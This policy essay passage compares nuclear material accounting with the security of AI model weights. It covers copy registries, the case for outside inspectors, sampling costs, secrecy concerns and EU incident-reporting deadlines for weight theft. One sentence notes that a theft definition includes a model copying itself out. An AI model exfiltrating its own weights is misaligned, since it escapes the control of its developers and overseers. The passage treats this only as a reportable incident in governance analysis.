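A nuclear operator doesn't have the last word on its own accounts. The NRC approves its plan, makes the plan a condition of the licence and sends inspectors, and the operator must base the accounts on measurements. The documents on AI weights leave much more to the developer:

| | What the organisation must list | How often it must check the list | Who checks the organisation |
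|---|---|---|---|
| US rules for Category I nuclear plants | Every item, and the measured amount of material | At least every 6 months | Independent assessors every 12 months, and NRC inspectors |
| EU Code | Devices and locations that store weights | No set interval | Mostly its own staff, with reports to the AI Office |
| RAND's list of weight controls | Production models | No set interval | Nobody, because the list is advice |
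| SL5 draft | No list of copies so far | – | Its own chief security officer or site security manager |

Samwald and colleagues do require companies to separate some duties. The executive who monitors risk management must not also be in charge of research or products, much as the manager of a nuclear plant's accounts must not answer to anyone in charge of production. Signatories should also test their defences with simulated attacks and test the integrity of their staff. But they need outside security reviews only if they lack the expertise to validate their own security.

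The AI Office receives a description of a signatory's security measures and any available reports from outside reviewers. It doesn't automatically receive the registry, though it could presumably ask for it. Its staff would then have to check whether the registry was accurate. The Code's chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, who would also have to oversee the testing of models for dangerous abilities.

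Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether their own arrangement, in which a company certifies itself, provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### The case for outside inspectors

Mitch and colleagues examined how US regulators and industry groups enforce security in several sectors, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. Their nuclear case covers the licensing of power plants, not the accounting of plutonium and uranium. They argue that AI companies may underinvest in security because a company that protects its models thoroughly pays the full cost and falls behind its rivals, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft.

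The electricity industry tried voluntary standards first, but some companies didn't follow them. In 2005 Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalise companies that didn't comply.

A developer that finds an unexplained copy while checking its ledger has a reason not to investigate thoroughly. A full investigation may mean having to tell customers and regulators about a theft, whereas the developer can close the case quietly by assuming that an engineer forgot to delete a file. The nuclear rules address a similar temptation by barring anyone who could have been responsible for a loss from taking the main role in resolving it. An outside inspector could apply the same rule to an AI company as a whole.

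Inspection is no guarantee of good security, as other sectors in the study show:

- In health care, the number of federal investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose. A government review in 2024 also found that the audits covered too little to assess how well organisations protected electronic records.
- In the payment card industry, some scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates.
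- For chemical plants, the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade. Its legal authority to enforce the programme then lapsed in 2023.

The payment card case is the most relevant to weights. An inspector who relied on a scanner that couldn't recognise a quantised file would certify a company with hundreds of unregistered quantised copies, so the inspector would need to test the scanner first.

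Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI. The strictest is closest to the NRC's system. Developers of high-risk models would register each model, submit a security plan for approval and accept in-person inspections. The government would also try to break into their systems, and could fine them or suspend their operations. The second option would make security a condition of selling to the federal government, and the third would have the industry certify its own members. Both would use outside assessors, but companies could choose not to take part. The fourth relies on voluntary cooperation with the government.

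They expect the first option to produce the best security and impose the heaviest burden. This is a judgement, because they found too little public data on the security of organisations under existing regimes to say which approach works best. Registering models would not be enough for weight accounting either, because the inspectors would know which models exist but not how many copies there are.

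### Cost, secrecy and new risks

Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that strict rules could keep new competitors out of the market, because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. The rules could also slow American developers while rivals in China face no similar requirements.

Most of a ledger's cost would come from building it and connecting it to the software that makes copies. An outside check can cost much less because inspectors can sample the entries. Suppose a developer's ledger lists the 1,848 copies that remained after training in the earlier census, but 18 of the entries are false. Inspectors who check about 280 random entries have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. They would still need a separate scan for copies the ledger doesn't list.

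Secrecy is a more difficult objection. A complete ledger shows where the weights are and who looks after them, so a leak would help an attacker choose a target. Governments may also object. Signatories to the EU Code normally send the AI Office their reports without redactions, but they must redact whatever their national security laws require. An American developer might therefore be unable to tell European officials how it protects models used for defence.

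Each inspector is also another person a spy could recruit or whose laptop an intruder could hack. Samwald and colleagues likewise recognise that the deeper access outside experts need to test models can put the models' security at risk, so the developer must take precautions.

The developer can limit what inspectors learn by having them work on its premises, pick entries by number and see the location of only those entries. Staff would compute the hashes on equipment that the inspectors had checked, so no weights would leave the site. Between visits, the inspectors would need to keep only the latest root of a tamper-evident log. They would still see parts of the building and the network, which carries some risk. But a company that already lets contractors repair its servers accepts a similar risk, and it could vet inspectors at least as strictly.

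### Reporting a theft

The EU Code requires signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where applicable to national authorities. The time allowed depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights | 5 days |
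| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep its records for at least five years.

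Samwald and colleagues define the theft of weights broadly. It includes a model copying itself out, and unauthorised access to weights in secure storage even if nobody can show that the intruder transferred them. The definition is less clear about an employee who has permission to use the weights and takes a copy home, although that would probably count as a serious breach anyway. An authorised engineer who forgets to delete a file has made an unregistered copy, but the company would not normally have to report it.

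California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set separate rules for reporting AI safety incidents, so a developer may have to report the same theft to several authorities.

The EU Code's five-day deadline is much longer than the one hour that a US nuclear licensee has to report a theft. The rules differ more on unexplained discrepancies. Suppose a scan on 1 March finds an unregistered copy, and on 20 March investigators first find evidence that an intruder made it. The first report is due by 25 March. If they never find such evidence, the Code doesn't require a report. By contrast, a Category I nuclear plant must report an inventory difference above the legal limit within 45 days of starting the count, whether or not anyone suspects theft.
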